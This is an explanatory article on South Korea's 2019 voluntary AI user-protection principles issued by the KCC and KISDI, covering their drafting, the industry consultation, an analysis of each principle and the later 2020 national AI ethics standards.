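# South Korea's 2019 Principles for a User-Centred Intelligent Information Society

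## How the principles were drafted, 2016 to October 2019

The Principles for a User-Centred Intelligent Information Society (이용자 중심의 지능정보사회를 위한 원칙) are seven voluntary principles for services that use artificial intelligence. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), then South Korea's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, published them on 11 November 2019 together with a state-funded research institute, the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI). The principles aim to protect users. They apply to government, companies and users, and carry no penalties.

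### The regulator and the institute

The KCC existed from 2008 until autumn 2025, when the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC) replaced it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists the KMCC among the authorities now writing guidance on AI, along with the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) and the privacy regulator. The MSIT is separate from the KCC and leads national AI policy.

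The Network Act, a central statute for online services in Korea, roughly shows how the KCC and the MSIT divided their work. The 2021 text, 법제처's *정보통신망 이용촉진 및 정보보호 등에 관한 법률* (2021), opens with a list of the offices responsible for each part of the law. KCC divisions handle spam, illegal content, the protection of minors, identity checks and general user policy. The MSIT handles hacking and payments charged to phone bills. So the KCC dealt mostly with what reaches people through a network and how providers treat them, though the split was not exact.

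The Korea Communications Commission had no general mandate over AI and came to the subject through the services it already oversaw. Two weeks after the principles were published, the law firm Shin & Kim explained the reasoning to its clients in *방송통신위원회 인공지능 윤리 원칙 발표* (2019). AI, big data and connected devices were entering broadcasting and telecoms services, so providers and users had to redefine their roles towards each other to keep the benefits and limit unforeseen technical and social risks.

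The commission was used to issuing non-binding texts. On 26 December 2019, six weeks after the AI principles, it announced guidelines on contracts for the use of internet networks. These also had no legal force, but according to Chambers' *Korea Communications Commission Announces “Guidelines on Fair Internet Network Use Agreement”* they could serve as a reference in disputes.

KISDI, which studies communications and digital policy, works for more than one part of government. It drafted the 2019 principles with the KCC. It then prepared the government-wide 2020 Ethical Standards with the MSIT, according to the ministry's press release, *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능(AI) 윤리기준* (과기정통부, 2020). The KCC also set up a policy centre for user protection inside the institute in January 2020, as Kim reported in *A Dedicated Organization for User Protection Policy in the Intelligent Information Age* for the newspaper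 Asia Economy.

### What "intelligent information society" means

The phrase 지능정보사회, literally "intelligent information society", became a policy term in Korea in 2016. That March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. 성 and 황 (2017) reviewed the early policy research in *지능정보시대의 전망과 정책대응 방향 모색* and dated the surge of interest in an "intelligent information age" to that match. They found less empirical work than they had expected and relied mainly on major reports and on foreign and Korean cases.

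In December 2016 a group of ministries, led by what is now the MSIT, issued a master plan for the transition to an intelligent information society. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) translates the ministries' definition of "intelligent information technology" as technology that uses ICT to carry out the higher-order information processing that humans do. It combines intelligence, which AI supplies, with information, which comes from data and networks. An intelligent information society is, roughly, one that runs on this combination. The term is wider than AI, which helps explain why the KCC and KISDI wrote about "intelligent information services" rather than only AI systems.

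One of the plan's main tasks was to set up an ethical and legal framework for these technologies. A presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution" followed in 2017 to carry out the plan. But in practice, ethics was a small part of the programme. Park and colleagues found that early policy focused on developing the technology and the industry, and that policymakers worried that early regulation would stifle innovation. Joint ministry reports of May 2018 and January 2019 still gave ethical problems relatively little space. The phrase "intelligent information society" entered statute in June 2020, in a framework act under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) that has separate articles on ethics and on users' rights.

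### Two earlier Korean documents

Kakao, the company behind Korea's dominant messaging app, published an ethics charter for its algorithms on 31 January 2018. Center for Research Ethics Information's *‘인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인’의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*, a Korean survey of AI ethics initiatives from about late 2020, counts it as the first in the country's industry. It originally had five points, which in paraphrase are these:

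- Kakao keeps all its work on algorithms within the ethics of society, and pursues human benefit and happiness through it.
- It guards against intentional social discrimination in the results of algorithms.
- It collects, analyses and uses training data in line with social ethics.
- It manages algorithms strictly, so that nobody can damage or influence them arbitrarily.
- It explains its algorithms sincerely, to keep users' trust, as far as this does not harm its competitiveness.

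Two of these are narrower than they look. The second covers only intentional discrimination, whereas the usual worry about machine learning is unintended bias that comes from the data. The last lets Kakao judge how much it can reasonably explain.

That second reservation recurred in later Korean texts. In July 2019 the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry body, held a forum on ethics and education, after which 72 of its member firms adopted a joint declaration. They accepted a duty to explain their products as far as they could without damaging trade secrets. The KCC and KISDI later qualified their transparency principle with the "legitimate interests" of companies. Kakao was among the companies they consulted, but the idea was common enough by then that it need not have come from any one firm.

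Also in 2018, the MSIT, the National Information Society Agency and the Information Culture Forum jointly released a charter and a set of guidelines for the intelligent information society. Park and colleagues call these Korea's first official AI-related ethics principles. The guidelines are known as PACT, after their four values: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. "Publicness" is a literal translation of 공공성 and means something like service to the public good. The guidelines make developers, providers and users responsible for carrying out these values.

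*Seoul PACT* (김, 2019), a paper from Seoul Women's University, makes the fullest case for building an ethics code this way. 김 argued that most existing proposals were aimed only at developers, which was inadequate because suppliers and users also shape what a system does. They also started from so many principles that an organisation could not easily tell which duties applied to it. 김 therefore kept to the four values and derived 38 standard guidelines from them, each applicable to one or more of the three roles. An organisation that plays several roles combines the guidelines for each. As an example, 김 derived a complete set for the Korean government as a future supplier of AI-based public services.

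Kim's paper appeared on 31 August 2019, in the middle of the KCC's consultation. Both documents give duties to users as well as to companies. The PACT approach sorts duties by role, so it covers the state when the state develops, supplies or uses a system. The KCC and KISDI named government as an addressee in its own right and wrote mostly shared principles for everybody. Shared principles are shorter and easier to agree on, but they make it harder for a company to work out its own duties.

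### From a commissioned study to a draft

The KCC's first known step was a 2017 study of ethical principles for the development of the intelligent information society, which it commissioned from the Korean Society for Internet Ethics (한국인터넷윤리학회), an academic association. The association held a seminar on the ethics of AI and robotics the same year, and in 2018 it did similar research for the interior ministry on standards for AI in electronic government. The Center for Research Ethics Information lists the KCC study among the association's activities but does not connect it with the 2019 principles. A connection is likely, since the KCC commissioned the study and it covered the same subject. The study's findings, and how many of them were used in the principles, are unknown.

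By 2018, at least three parts of the Korean government were funding or publishing work on AI ethics: the KCC, the MSIT and the interior ministry. The field was small and their efforts overlapped, but the KCC was distinctive in approaching the subject from the user's perspective.

In the second step, in 2018, a user forum called the 지능정보화 이용자 포럼 (literally "intelligent informatisation user forum") carried out the basic research for the principles. The Center, whose entry cites the KCC's own announcement, credits the forum with this work but does not list its members. The forum's name is therefore weak evidence that ordinary users, or organisations speaking for them, sat on it. It may equally have been a panel of specialists on user policy.

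In October 2018 KISDI published a study of AI ethics by industry, in which its researchers complained that Korean work had stopped at general norms, referring to the charter for intelligent robots and the guidelines and charter for the intelligent information society, including PACT. They wanted the discussion to move to particular applications, and they examined four: self-driving cars, medical AI, automated financial advice and autonomous weapons. Nine months later KISDI was consulting on another general text, although it already knew the weakness of the format. This was compatible with the study's criticism, since a regulator may want a common base before it writes rules for particular services.

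Two international texts appeared in the spring of 2019, before the draft went out for comment. In April the European Commission released its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, in which an expert group set out seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. In May the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes Korea, adopted a recommendation with five principles for AI. Korea chaired the expert group behind the OECD text, which had more than fifty members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia. Park and colleagues describe Korea's role in the drafting and negotiation as active.

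Other AI guidelines were also circulating that spring. AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書２０１９（案）概要* (2019), a Japanese government panel's overview from April, covers the European Commission's guidelines, Japan's own seven principles for a human-centred AI society and a long document from the engineers' association IEEE. Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces Guidelines to Promote Ethical AI Development* (2019), written by Korean lawyers for foreign clients, introduces the KCC's text as "similar principles" to the European ones.

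Two of the seven headings that the KCC and KISDI settled on also match the foreign texts. "Transparency and explainability" is the heading of an OECD principle, and "privacy and data governance" is one of the European requirements. The KCC and KISDI appear to have borrowed these headings, but the decision to write principles was Korean and came earlier, since the 2017 study and the 2018 forum both preceded the foreign texts.

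### The July 2019 draft and the BSA submission

By July 2019 KISDI had released a draft for comment, which BSA (2019) calls a discussion paper. Its title was 지능정보사회 이용자 보호 원칙, which BSA gives in English as "Principles for Protection of Users in the Intelligent Information Society". Before November, "user-centred" replaced "protection of users" in the title. The change is unexplained, and BSA had not asked for it.

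The draft is known only in part, through BSA's submission of 16 July, the only comments on it to have come to light. According to the submission, the draft covered transparency, explainability, non-discrimination and accountability. Its introduction also discussed encouraging innovative services and the need to "accelerate" the development of the intelligent information society, so the growth agenda of the 2016 plan was present even in a text about protection. BSA addressed KISDI throughout and thanked it for the opportunity to comment, which suggests that the institute ran the consultation.

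BSA | The Software Alliance is a trade association for software companies. Its 33 members at the time included Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Apple, Oracle, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, and none was Korean. Many sell to other businesses and do not deal with the public. In a friendly submission, BSA found the draft balanced between protecting users and promoting Korean industry, and largely in agreement with its own AI policy agenda. It then asked for changes under three headings.

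Under the first heading, BSA asked KISDI to state explicitly that the principles are flexible and based on risk. BSA argued that the dangers of an AI system depend on its use and that no single approach suits every case. It therefore wanted the principles to be neutral between technologies and to avoid overly prescriptive requirements or a focus on compliance. It also wanted a guaranteed process for involving many kinds of stakeholder in future policy. Its most specific request concerned explainability, the ability to give reasons for a system's predictions or decisions. BSA wanted a higher standard only for systems that pose a significant risk to a large number of people.

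BSA's proposal is partly sensible, because a detailed account of why a music app chose a song is not worth the effort, and a firm that must explain every decision may explain them all poorly. But BSA's test considers both the size of the risk and the number of people exposed to it, and the second part is hard to defend in a document about protecting users. A system that wrongly cuts off a few people from a service they depend on would not meet the test for requiring an explanation. The published principle depends on whether a service has a significant effect on the user, regardless of how many users are affected. It is impossible to tell whether KISDI moved partway towards BSA's position or had that threshold in the draft all along.

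The second heading was trust. BSA recommended that KISDI name promoting trust as a basic goal of the principles. It argued that consumers need meaningful information, but that AI results are difficult to explain because the systems find patterns people would not have guessed. Publishing algorithms, source code or data sets does not provide that information, BSA wrote, since nobody can make sense of them in isolation. It referred to "recent research" on this point without naming any. The claim is plausible for consumers, because very few people could learn anything from the code of a recommendation engine. But a regulator or an outside auditor may want the code and the data for other purposes, such as testing whether a system treats groups differently.

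BSA then proposed additions to the principles that would serve trust:

- *Fairness* as the basis of non-discrimination, with measures to evaluate systems for inappropriate or unconscious bias.
- An idea of *accountability* that includes a process for dealing with unexpected problems after a product is in use.
- *Accuracy*, meaning attention to the quality of data and, where possible, the identification of sources of error in inputs and outputs.
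- *Provenance*, meaning that developers assess and document the data they train on, including how they collected it and how the system uses it over time, consistently with their other duties on keeping data.

It also gave examples of good practice, such as organisations testing their own systems against set goals and giving consumers a way to request information, get guidance and have their concerns addressed.

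These are the most demanding parts of the submission. A duty to document training data is more concrete than anything in Kakao's charter, and a company could fail to meet it. These parts are a little at odds with the plea against prescriptive rules, but BSA wanted them as considerations in a voluntary text, for companies to apply as the risk required.

Under its third heading, BSA asked for principles that promote innovation as well as ones that reduce risk. It wanted KISDI to explicitly guarantee the free movement of data within Korea and across its borders, and it wanted the government to make more of its non-sensitive data available and remove barriers to data analysis. BSA presented both requests as ways to spread the benefits of AI. The first plainly also served its members' commercial interests, since a cloud provider that must keep Korean data in Korea has to build or rent capacity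 there. Of all the requests, this one was the least connected to protecting users, and in some cases it would work against them, because personal data that leaves the country is harder for a Korean regulator to track.

None of the seven published principles is about cross-border data, and none has accuracy or provenance as its heading. BSA got the larger thing it wanted, a flexible text without prescriptive requirements, but KISDI and the KCC may well have intended that from the start.

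### Who took part in the consultation

The consultation on the main contents of the principles went on until October 2019. The Center for Research Ethics Information describes it as a process of gathering opinions from ICT companies and experts, and gives names for the companies:

| Group | Named participants |
| --- | --- |
| Korean internet, electronics and AI companies | Kakao, Samsung Electronics, Saltlux |
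| Korean telecoms operators | KT, SK Telecom, LG U+ |
| Korean arms of US companies, and Netflix | Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, Netflix |
| Trade association | BSA Korea |

The list includes six Korean companies, six American ones and a lobby group, BSA. IBM, Microsoft and Intel were also members of BSA, so they had two routes into the process. Surprisingly for a consultation about AI services and their users, the list does not include Naver, which runs Korea's leading search portal. But it ends with 등 ("and others"), which may cover Naver. The experts are not named in this account.

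No consumer organisation or civic group appears in the list either. Because the list is open-ended, one could have taken part without being named, and the 2018 forum may have included some. But the list includes a small AI firm, Saltlux, and a foreign trade association, so its compiler would probably also have named a prominent consumer body if one had taken part. By comparison, the Ministry of Science and ICT's release on the 2020 Ethical Standards mentions a public hearing and includes civic groups among those consulted.

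Such groups were easy to find in 2019. In March, the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law launched an AI policy forum that had around fifty members, including civic groups. On 5 July, eleven days before BSA sent its comments, KISDI itself co-organised the annual Korea Internet Governance Forum with civic groups. Kr-IGF's *Republic of Korea IGF Report 2019* (2019) lists a session on AI ethics in the programme, though there is no sign that the draft came up there.

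Under one of the seven principles, public bodies should open regular channels for both providers and users to give their views on policy. However, the only participants on record in the drafting are providers, their trade association and unnamed experts.

A year later, in November 2020, the Consumers Union of Korea published a bill of consumer rights for the age of AI, which may indicate what a consumer organisation would have asked for. Park and colleagues say it followed a year of discussion among experts. Most of its eight principles would have been familiar to KISDI, including transparency, safety, non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. The eighth is relief for people who have suffered damage, which the KCC and KISDI did not give a separate principle.

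## What the seven principles say, November 2019

The KCC presented the principles as basic rules for government, companies and users to follow together so that users' rights and interests are adequately protected in an age of AI. Shin & Kim describes them as pre-emptive because the KCC acted before AI became part of daily life.

The commonly circulated text is a summary with one sentence for each principle. The Center for Research Ethics Information prints it with a reference to the KCC's announcement, and Shin & Kim's Korean bulletin uses almost the same words, so both probably copied an official summary. The full document may define terms that the summary leaves undefined. The English versions below are new translations from the Korean. Shin & Kim's English bulletin is firmer than the Korean text because it turns several plain statements into "must". It also adds remarks on traceability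 and accessibility that are not in the Korean. These remarks closely resemble the European Commission's short description of its own requirements from April 2019, and Shin & Kim probably took them from there.

The summary does not define "user" either. In Korean communications law the word generally means a person who uses a provider's service, which leaves out some of the people AI affects. The Center's example of AI discrimination is a personnel department that filters job applications by machine. The employer is the user of that software, though the harm falls on the applicant. The principles on dignity and discrimination are broad enough to cover the applicant, but the duty to give understandable information refers only to users.

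### People-centred service

The first principle requires intelligent information services to be provided and used in a people-centred way that guarantees basic freedoms and rights and can protect human dignity. It applies to using services as well as providing them, so it covers companies, public bodies and individuals.

This is the only principle that mentions dignity. Its position suggests that the other six serve it, but no rule covers conflicts between them, such as when a company's interest in secrecy conflicts with a user's rights. The word "direction" (방향) limits what the principle requires. Services have to develop in a certain direction but don't have to reach any minimum, so few commercial services would plainly fail.

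The principle of people-centred service does not give users the right to switch off an automated service or ask for a human instead. User choice is not one of the seven principles, and the KCC addressed it later in rules for particular services.

### Transparency and explainability

This principle is the most detailed of the seven and the only one with an explicit reservation for companies. It contains a duty to prepare information and a duty to be able to explain, which apply in different circumstances.

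The information duty applies when a service significantly affects the user. Somebody, presumably the provider, must then prepare relevant information in a form the user can understand, as far as this does not infringe the company's legitimate interests. The explanation duty applies when a service has harmed users' basic rights. The provider must then be able to explain the main factors on which it based a prediction, recommendation or decision.

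The principles do not define "significant effect" (중대한 영향) or list examples. A refused loan would surely count and a badly chosen song would not, but the company makes the first judgment, and possibly the only one, on everything in between. The verb 작성 means to draw up or write a document, not to provide or publish it. The information was surely meant for users, since it has to be understandable to them, but under a literal reading a company could comply by writing a clear explanation without showing it to them.

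"Legitimate interests" include trade secrets. They could also include fraud detection, where telling customers exactly what triggers an alert would help fraudsters, so some reservation is reasonable. The problem is that only the company has the task of weighing its interests against the user's.

In the Korean sentence, the reservation applies only to the information duty. On this reading, a company that has harmed somebody's basic rights cannot cite business secrets to withhold the main factors. This improves on Kakao's charter, which made every explanation subject to the company's competitiveness.

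The explanation duty requires a company to be *able* to explain (설명할 수 있어야 한다), so before any complaint arises it has to choose a system, or keep records, that will let it recover the main factors later. The summary does not specify who should receive the explanation, which could be the user, the regulator or a court. In its English bulletin, Shin & Kim writes that an explanation "must be provided" and equates this with traceability. A company may well need traceable records to meet the duty, but the Korean text does not specify a method.

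The company owes a user an account of the main factors in their case only once there is harm to a basic right. The Korean term, 기본권, refers to constitutional rights such as equality and privacy, and does not obviously cover losing money or access to a service. The condition is also circular in discrimination cases, because a user who suspects that a system treated people of a certain age worse would need to know the main factors to show the harm that entitles them to that information. Many ordinary complaints will be serious enough to entitle the user to general information about the service but not to an explanation of their own case.

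The wording of the explanation duty probably comes from the OECD recommendation of May 2019, which refers to the factors and logic behind a "prediction, recommendation or decision" in that order. The KCC and KISDI kept this list but left out the OECD's aim of letting people use the information to challenge the outcome. The OECD text is also more generous in covering anyone whom a system has adversely affected.

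### Accountability and safety

Under the accountability principle, members of the intelligent information society recognise a shared responsibility for the proper functioning of services and for guaranteeing people-centred values. They also comply with the relevant laws and contracts. The heading, 책임성, can mean accountability or responsibility. Shin & Kim chose "responsibility", which fits the content better because accountability normally means that one party must answer to another, and the principle doesn't specify who answers to whom.

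The second half adds little, because laws and contracts bind people anyway. Contracts may even favour the company, which usually writes the standard terms.

There is a serious argument for sharing responsibility. The Center describes a workshop on robot ethics in October 2018 where 이중원 of the University of Seoul argued that humans must ultimately bear responsibility for AI, but that when a group of people has made the thing that affects others, society needs to reach an agreement about it. AI services often involve several firms, with one training a model, another building a product on it and a third offering the product to the public. The argument supports dividing responsibility among them, but the principle does not divide it. The PACT guidelines of 2018 at least distinguished developers, providers and users.

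Under the safety principle, everyone should try to develop and use safe and trustworthy services, and providers and users should set up and run a voluntary system to prepare for the harm that services may cause. Shin & Kim's English bulletin calls this an "autonomous response system", which could suggest an automated one. In the Korean, 자율적인 means that the participants govern the system themselves, and 대비 means preparing in advance.

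Such a system makes more sense for a hospital or shop that uses a supplier's AI, or perhaps for an organisation of users, than for an individual using a navigation app. Those who run the system decide what it contains. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Association's declaration of July 2019 was more concrete. Its signatories agreed that companies should train the people involved, build in controls that can remove a hazard immediately in an emergency, and take responsibility after a product is on the market.

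### Non-discrimination

This principle's heading, 차별금지, literally means "prohibition of discrimination", but the sentence under it is much weaker. Its unnamed addressees are to recognise that intelligent information services can cause social and economic unfairness or gaps, and to try to minimise discriminatory elements at every stage of developing and using algorithms.

Shin & Kim's Korean version has 노력하여야 합니다 ("must make an effort") here, while the Center's has the plain form 노력한다 ("make an effort"). Korean rules often use the plain form for duties too, so the difference matters little, especially in a voluntary text.

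The principle has a wide scope but little force. Unlike Kakao's charter, it is not limited to intentional discrimination. This matters because missing data can lead to unintentional discrimination, and the Center notes that data on women, disabled people and ethnic minorities can be difficult to collect. Because the principle refers to every stage, it also covers a company that buys a well-tested model and then applies it unfairly.

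### Participation, and privacy and data governance

The participation principle gives members of the intelligent information society access, without discrimination, to the public process of making user policy. Public bodies must create regular channels for providers and users to give their views in a meaningful way.

The clearest duty in the document is to set up a regular channel for hearing users' views on policy. The document assigns this duty to the state, not to companies, and outsiders can check whether the channel exists. Shin & Kim's English bulletin does not identify who must set it up. The duty covers only policy, so users get no say in the design of a particular service, and public bodies do not have to reply to what they hear.

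The last principle opens with the least qualified wording of the seven, which requires the protection of personal information and privacy throughout the development, supply and use of services. It then calls for members to take part in a continuing exchange of views to balance privacy against the enjoyment of technological benefits, so it leaves that balance unsettled.

The term "data governance" appears only in the heading. The European guidelines cover data quality, data integrity and access to data under the same heading, but the Korean summary covers none of these.

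Some companies already had practices that would make the principle more specific, though it does not require them. According to the Center, Naver reviewed new services for legal and privacy problems before launch and published statistics twice a year on the user information it had handed to investigators.

### A hypothetical case: a refused instalment plan

Suppose that a customer of a Korean telecoms operator applies to pay for a new phone in 24 monthly instalments. The operator's AI system scores the application and refuses it, and the shop assistant can only say that "the system" did not approve it. Such a decision falls within the KCC's field and matters much more to some customers than to others.

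The operator would first have to consider whether the refusal has a significant effect. It might significantly affect a delivery driver who needs the phone for work and cannot pay the full price upfront, but perhaps not somebody who only wanted a newer model. If the effect is significant, the operator should have written an understandable account of how it assesses applications, for example by scoring payment history and length of contract. It could withhold the exact thresholds as a legitimate interest, since applicants might otherwise change their behaviour to pass.

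To get an explanation of this particular refusal, the customer would also need to have suffered harm to a basic right. Being refused credit for a phone is probably not enough. If the score depended on the customer's age or on something closely connected with disability, the right to equality might be at stake, and the operator should then be able to identify the main factors. But the customer has no reliable way to find out that age played a part, and so may never get an explanation.

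The other principles would bear on the case as follows:

- *People-centred service*: The operator should assess applications in a way that respects the customer's rights and dignity. A person who can reconsider refusals would be a natural way to do this, but the principle does not require one.
- *Accountability*: The operator should follow the law and its own contract terms. If it bought the scoring system, it shares responsibility with the supplier in unspecified proportions.
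- *Safety*: The operator should have a plan for wrongful refusals, for instance after a data error marks paid bills as unpaid.
- *Non-discrimination*: The operator should look for groups that its system refuses unfairly and try to reduce the problem. It does not have to publish what it finds.
- *Participation*: The customer can tell the authorities what the policy on automated refusals should be. This does not reopen the application.
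- *Privacy and data governance*: The operator should protect the personal data in the application and in the score.

The customer could not use the principles to compel any of this, because they give no right to an explanation, a human review, a new decision or compensation, and set no penalty for operators that ignore them. Any enforceable claim would have to rest on telecoms, consumer or privacy law. How telecoms law applied was uncertain for years. Digital Today's *Bamituui publishes first telecommunications law interpretation guide for AI service providers* reports that the KCC's successor eventually issued a guide on how the user-protection provisions of two communications statutes might apply to AI services, because it was sometimes unclear whether those provisions applied at all.

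### The final wording beside BSA's requests

BSA had commented on the draft in July 2019. Its main requests compare with the November wording like this:

| BSA's request | November 2019 wording |
| --- | --- |
| Flexible principles without overly prescriptive requirements | Match: the wording is general and sets no technical standards |
| An explicit statement that the principles are based on risk | No statement, although both transparency duties depend on the seriousness of the effect |
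| A higher standard of explainability only for significant risks to many people | Partial match: seriousness counts, the number of people does not |
| Explicit neutrality between technologies | No statement, although no principle singles out a technology |
| A process for involving many kinds of stakeholder | Match: the participation principle and a promised council |
| Promoting trust as a basic goal | Not a separate goal; the safety principle mentions trustworthy services |
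| Fairness, with measures to evaluate systems for bias | Partial match: an effort to minimise discrimination, without evaluation |
| A process for unexpected problems after a product is in use | Partial match: preparation for harm, under safety |
| Accuracy and provenance of data | Absent |
| Free movement of data and more open government data | Absent |

Several of the items that the principles omit or only partly cover would have given companies specific tasks, such as documenting training data or evaluating a system for bias. On these items, the software lobby had proposed more demanding content than the regulator published. BSA also gave an example of good practice in which consumers can request information and have their concerns addressed. The seven principles do not provide for this in individual cases.

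The matches between BSA's requests and the final principles are poor evidence of influence, since the July draft may already have contained the same provisions. Other companies in the consultation may have asked for the same things, and the OECD recommendation is a more likely source for part of the transparency principle. Showing that BSA changed the text would require the July draft and the other submissions.

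### The case for and against voluntary principles

The principles' most obvious weakness is that they have no legal force, but their wording would cause problems even in a binding text. If everyone shares responsibility for a service, each participant can blame another when it fails. The word "minimise" creates a similar loophole. If an operator refuses 30% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones with the same payment record, then narrows the gap from ten percentage points to eight, it can claim to have minimised discrimination, because the principles set no required level and no standard for how much effort or expense is enough. None of the principles covers how to remedy harm afterwards. The financial regulator was more ambitious in July 2020, when it planned standards on who is liable for harm from AI in financial services and how consumers obtain relief.

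One argument for the KCC's approach is that AI services were changing quickly in 2019 and the KCC had little experience of the harm they might do. It can revise principles much more easily than parliament can amend a statute. According to Shin & Kim, it intended to keep gathering opinions and to supplement the principles as the technology developed. 이중원 similarly argued in 2018 that ethics allows developers to regulate themselves in areas where the law cannot.

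Park and colleagues point out that whether early regulation stifles innovation is disputed. Regulation can raise costs and discourage firms from taking risks, but it can also create trust in a technology and so help its market. The result depends on the country. The fear of lost innovation is therefore a weaker argument against early regulation than the regulator's lack of knowledge. But that lack of knowledge does not justify having no reporting at all. The KCC could have asked companies to publish each year what they had done under each principle. This would have prescribed nothing about their technology, and the regulator would have learned a good deal from it.

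Companies did have one reason to take the principles seriously. Shin & Kim thought the KCC would very likely base future regulation on them, and advised its clients to follow the discussion and contribute to it. A firm that had already prepared understandable information would have less to change if a binding rule came. But this incentive is modest, and it depends on companies expecting such a rule. In August 2026, experts criticized a new set of national principles on the same grounds as the 2019 text, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

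### Continued effort and a standing council

A short passage on joint efforts to protect users follows the seven principles. In it, members of the intelligent information society agree to continue their voluntary efforts to uphold its basic values, based on the shared principles. They also agree to form and run a council (협의회) where members can hold substantive, continuing discussions about user protection.

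The council is the only new institution in the document. The summary does not specify who would convene it, how many seats users would have or how often it would meet. Its stated task is discussion, with no mention of handling complaints or checking whether companies follow the principles.

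## Follow-up and the national AI ethics standards, December 2019 to 2020

After publishing the principles, the KCC planned to promote them abroad and then work out with companies and users how to apply them. In late November 2019 Shin & Kim told clients that the commission would hold an international conference that December, on the theme "AI for Trust", to present the principles and try to build international agreement on how to protect users. It is uncertain whether the conference took place, and no programme, speech or report from it has come to light. In January 2020 the KCC announced plans for an annual international conference on the same subject, which is consistent with the first having been held in December or delayed.

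### The policy centre and the missing council

The KCC announced the Intelligent Information Society Policy Center on 2 January 2020. According to Kim, the centre had two divisions. The Research Innovation Division was to study the social and ethical effects of the new technologies and how other countries protect users by law. It was also to run panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly and can show how their views of AI services change with experience. The centre would use this work to propose policy changes. Choi Seong-ho, who headed the KCC's user policy bureau, cited Britain's data ethics centre as a precedent.

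The Policy Implementation Division was to handle the institute's work with outsiders. It would run the annual conference and an online platform where anyone could read research and give an opinion. It would also form a public-private council of users, businesses and experts to discuss practical measures for implementing the 2019 principles.

The platform and the council came closest to the regular channel that the participation principle requires of public bodies. The surveys fit less well because researchers choose the questions and users cannot raise new ones. Even the platform would have met the principle's call for meaningful input only if someone at the commission had to consider the comments, and Kim's report mentions no such duty.

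The council appeared again two weeks later in the KCC's work plan for 2020, which Asia Economy's *Growing 'Native OTT' to Compete with Netflix and YouTube* covered mainly for its plans to support Korean streaming services. On AI, the new centre would work through public-private bodies to discuss practical measures for protecting users. The KCC also undertook to review and block videos of digital sex crimes within 24 hours, but it set no such measurable target for AI.

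There is no known membership list, minutes or guidance from this council, and it may never have met. Covid-19 reached Korea that month and could have delayed it. The KCC's successor, the KMCC, now runs a Public-Private Council for AI Service User Protection with KISDI. Asia Economy's *Examining the Side Effects of AI Services* reports that the council's second term began on 12 May 2026, with 35 experts from universities, industry, the legal profession and civil society, and the same chairman as in the first. This is probably a newer council than the one planned in 2020, since otherwise its first term would have lasted about six years.

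The centre did open, but its work soon went beyond the KCC's principles. Koo's *Seeking Human-Centered AI* reported that the MSIT and KISDI planned to hold a seminar on 2 February 2021, where the centre's director, Moon Jung-wook, would present the 2020 Ethical Standards and the main tasks for the coming year. The KCC had set up the centre thirteen months earlier to work on user protection, and its director was now due to explain another ministry's document. One talk is weak evidence that the centre had dropped the 2019 principles, but its staff now also had to work on a broader national text.

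### The National AI Strategy

That national text came out of the National AI Strategy, which all the ministries announced together on 17 December 2019, five weeks after the KCC's principles. The Strategy has three areas, nine strategies and 100 tasks, according to Shin & Kim's bulletin of 23 December 2019. The first area, building AI, covers data, research, regulation and start-ups. The second covers skills and the use of AI in industry and government. The third, living in harmony with AI, has only two strategies, one on jobs and one on preventing harmful side effects.

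The Government of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) is optimistic in tone. Its English edition includes a speech to software developers in which the president described AI as "approaching us as a new civilization" and mentioned the AI speakers that the government was giving to old people living alone.

The strategy's basic approach to regulation was to allow first and regulate later (先허용-後규제). The ministries planned a roadmap for "comprehensive negative regulation", under which a new service is legal unless a rule forbids it. They also planned a basic law with principles for the AI era and measures against side effects, and a working group to find and fix problems in existing laws. Shin & Kim describes the group as including ministries, specialist agencies, companies and academics. This open-ended list does not mention users or civic groups, although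 civic groups were then opposing the government's plans for big data and pseudonymised personal information.

The strategy also promised to open all public data that could be disclosed, which was close to what BSA had asked KISDI for in July. Companies would get supervised access to data that the state could not release. For example, developers of an airport system for identifying and tracking people would train algorithms in a separate secure space on 90 million facial records held by the justice ministry. The KCC had just called for continuing discussion of how to balance privacy with the benefits of technology, but the ministries seem to have already decided this for the airport project.

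Ethics was a small part of this. According to Park and colleagues, one of the strategies called for standards for trustworthy AI in line with global norms, but did not specify their content or any method of governance. Shin & Kim's bulletin, which runs to several pages, does not mention the item, and its examples for the strategy on side effects are cyberattacks and deepfakes. But the item had consequences that the KCC's plans did not, because the MSIT took on the task and finished it within about a year.

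### Drafting the 2020 Ethical Standards

The work began in April 2020, when the MSIT formed a research group of specialists in AI and ethics. According to the MSIT's release, the group compared the main Korean and foreign principles, related them to theories in moral philosophy and wrote a draft. The ministry then spent three months collecting opinions from universities, companies and civic groups. It published the draft on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and presented the final text on 23 December to the presidential committee on the fourth industrial revolution. The public therefore had less than four weeks to respond to the draft. Park and colleagues write that the group collected opinions for a year, which cannot be right if it started in April.

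At least one passage changed in those weeks. Shin & Kim's note of 1 December 2020 summarises the draft's third principle as saying that AI technology's purpose and instrumental value follow from the user's own aims. The final version requires AI to serve as a tool that human life needs, and requires the process to be ethical too. This is an improvement, since a user's aims may be bad. Several duties also sound firmer in the note than in the final text. For example, the note includes a duty to give users a means of control when an AI system fails, while the final text only asks developers and others to try to do so. But the note is a summary, and Shin & Kim may have shortened the sentences.

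The highest value of the 2020 Ethical Standards is "humanity", and three principles serve it: human dignity, the public good of society and the purposefulness of technology. Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions* lists in English the ten requirements below these principles. Developers and users of AI should uphold human rights, protect privacy, respect diversity and avoid using AI to harm people. Under "publicness" and "solidarity", they should also serve the common good and consider different groups and future generations. The remaining requirements are data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

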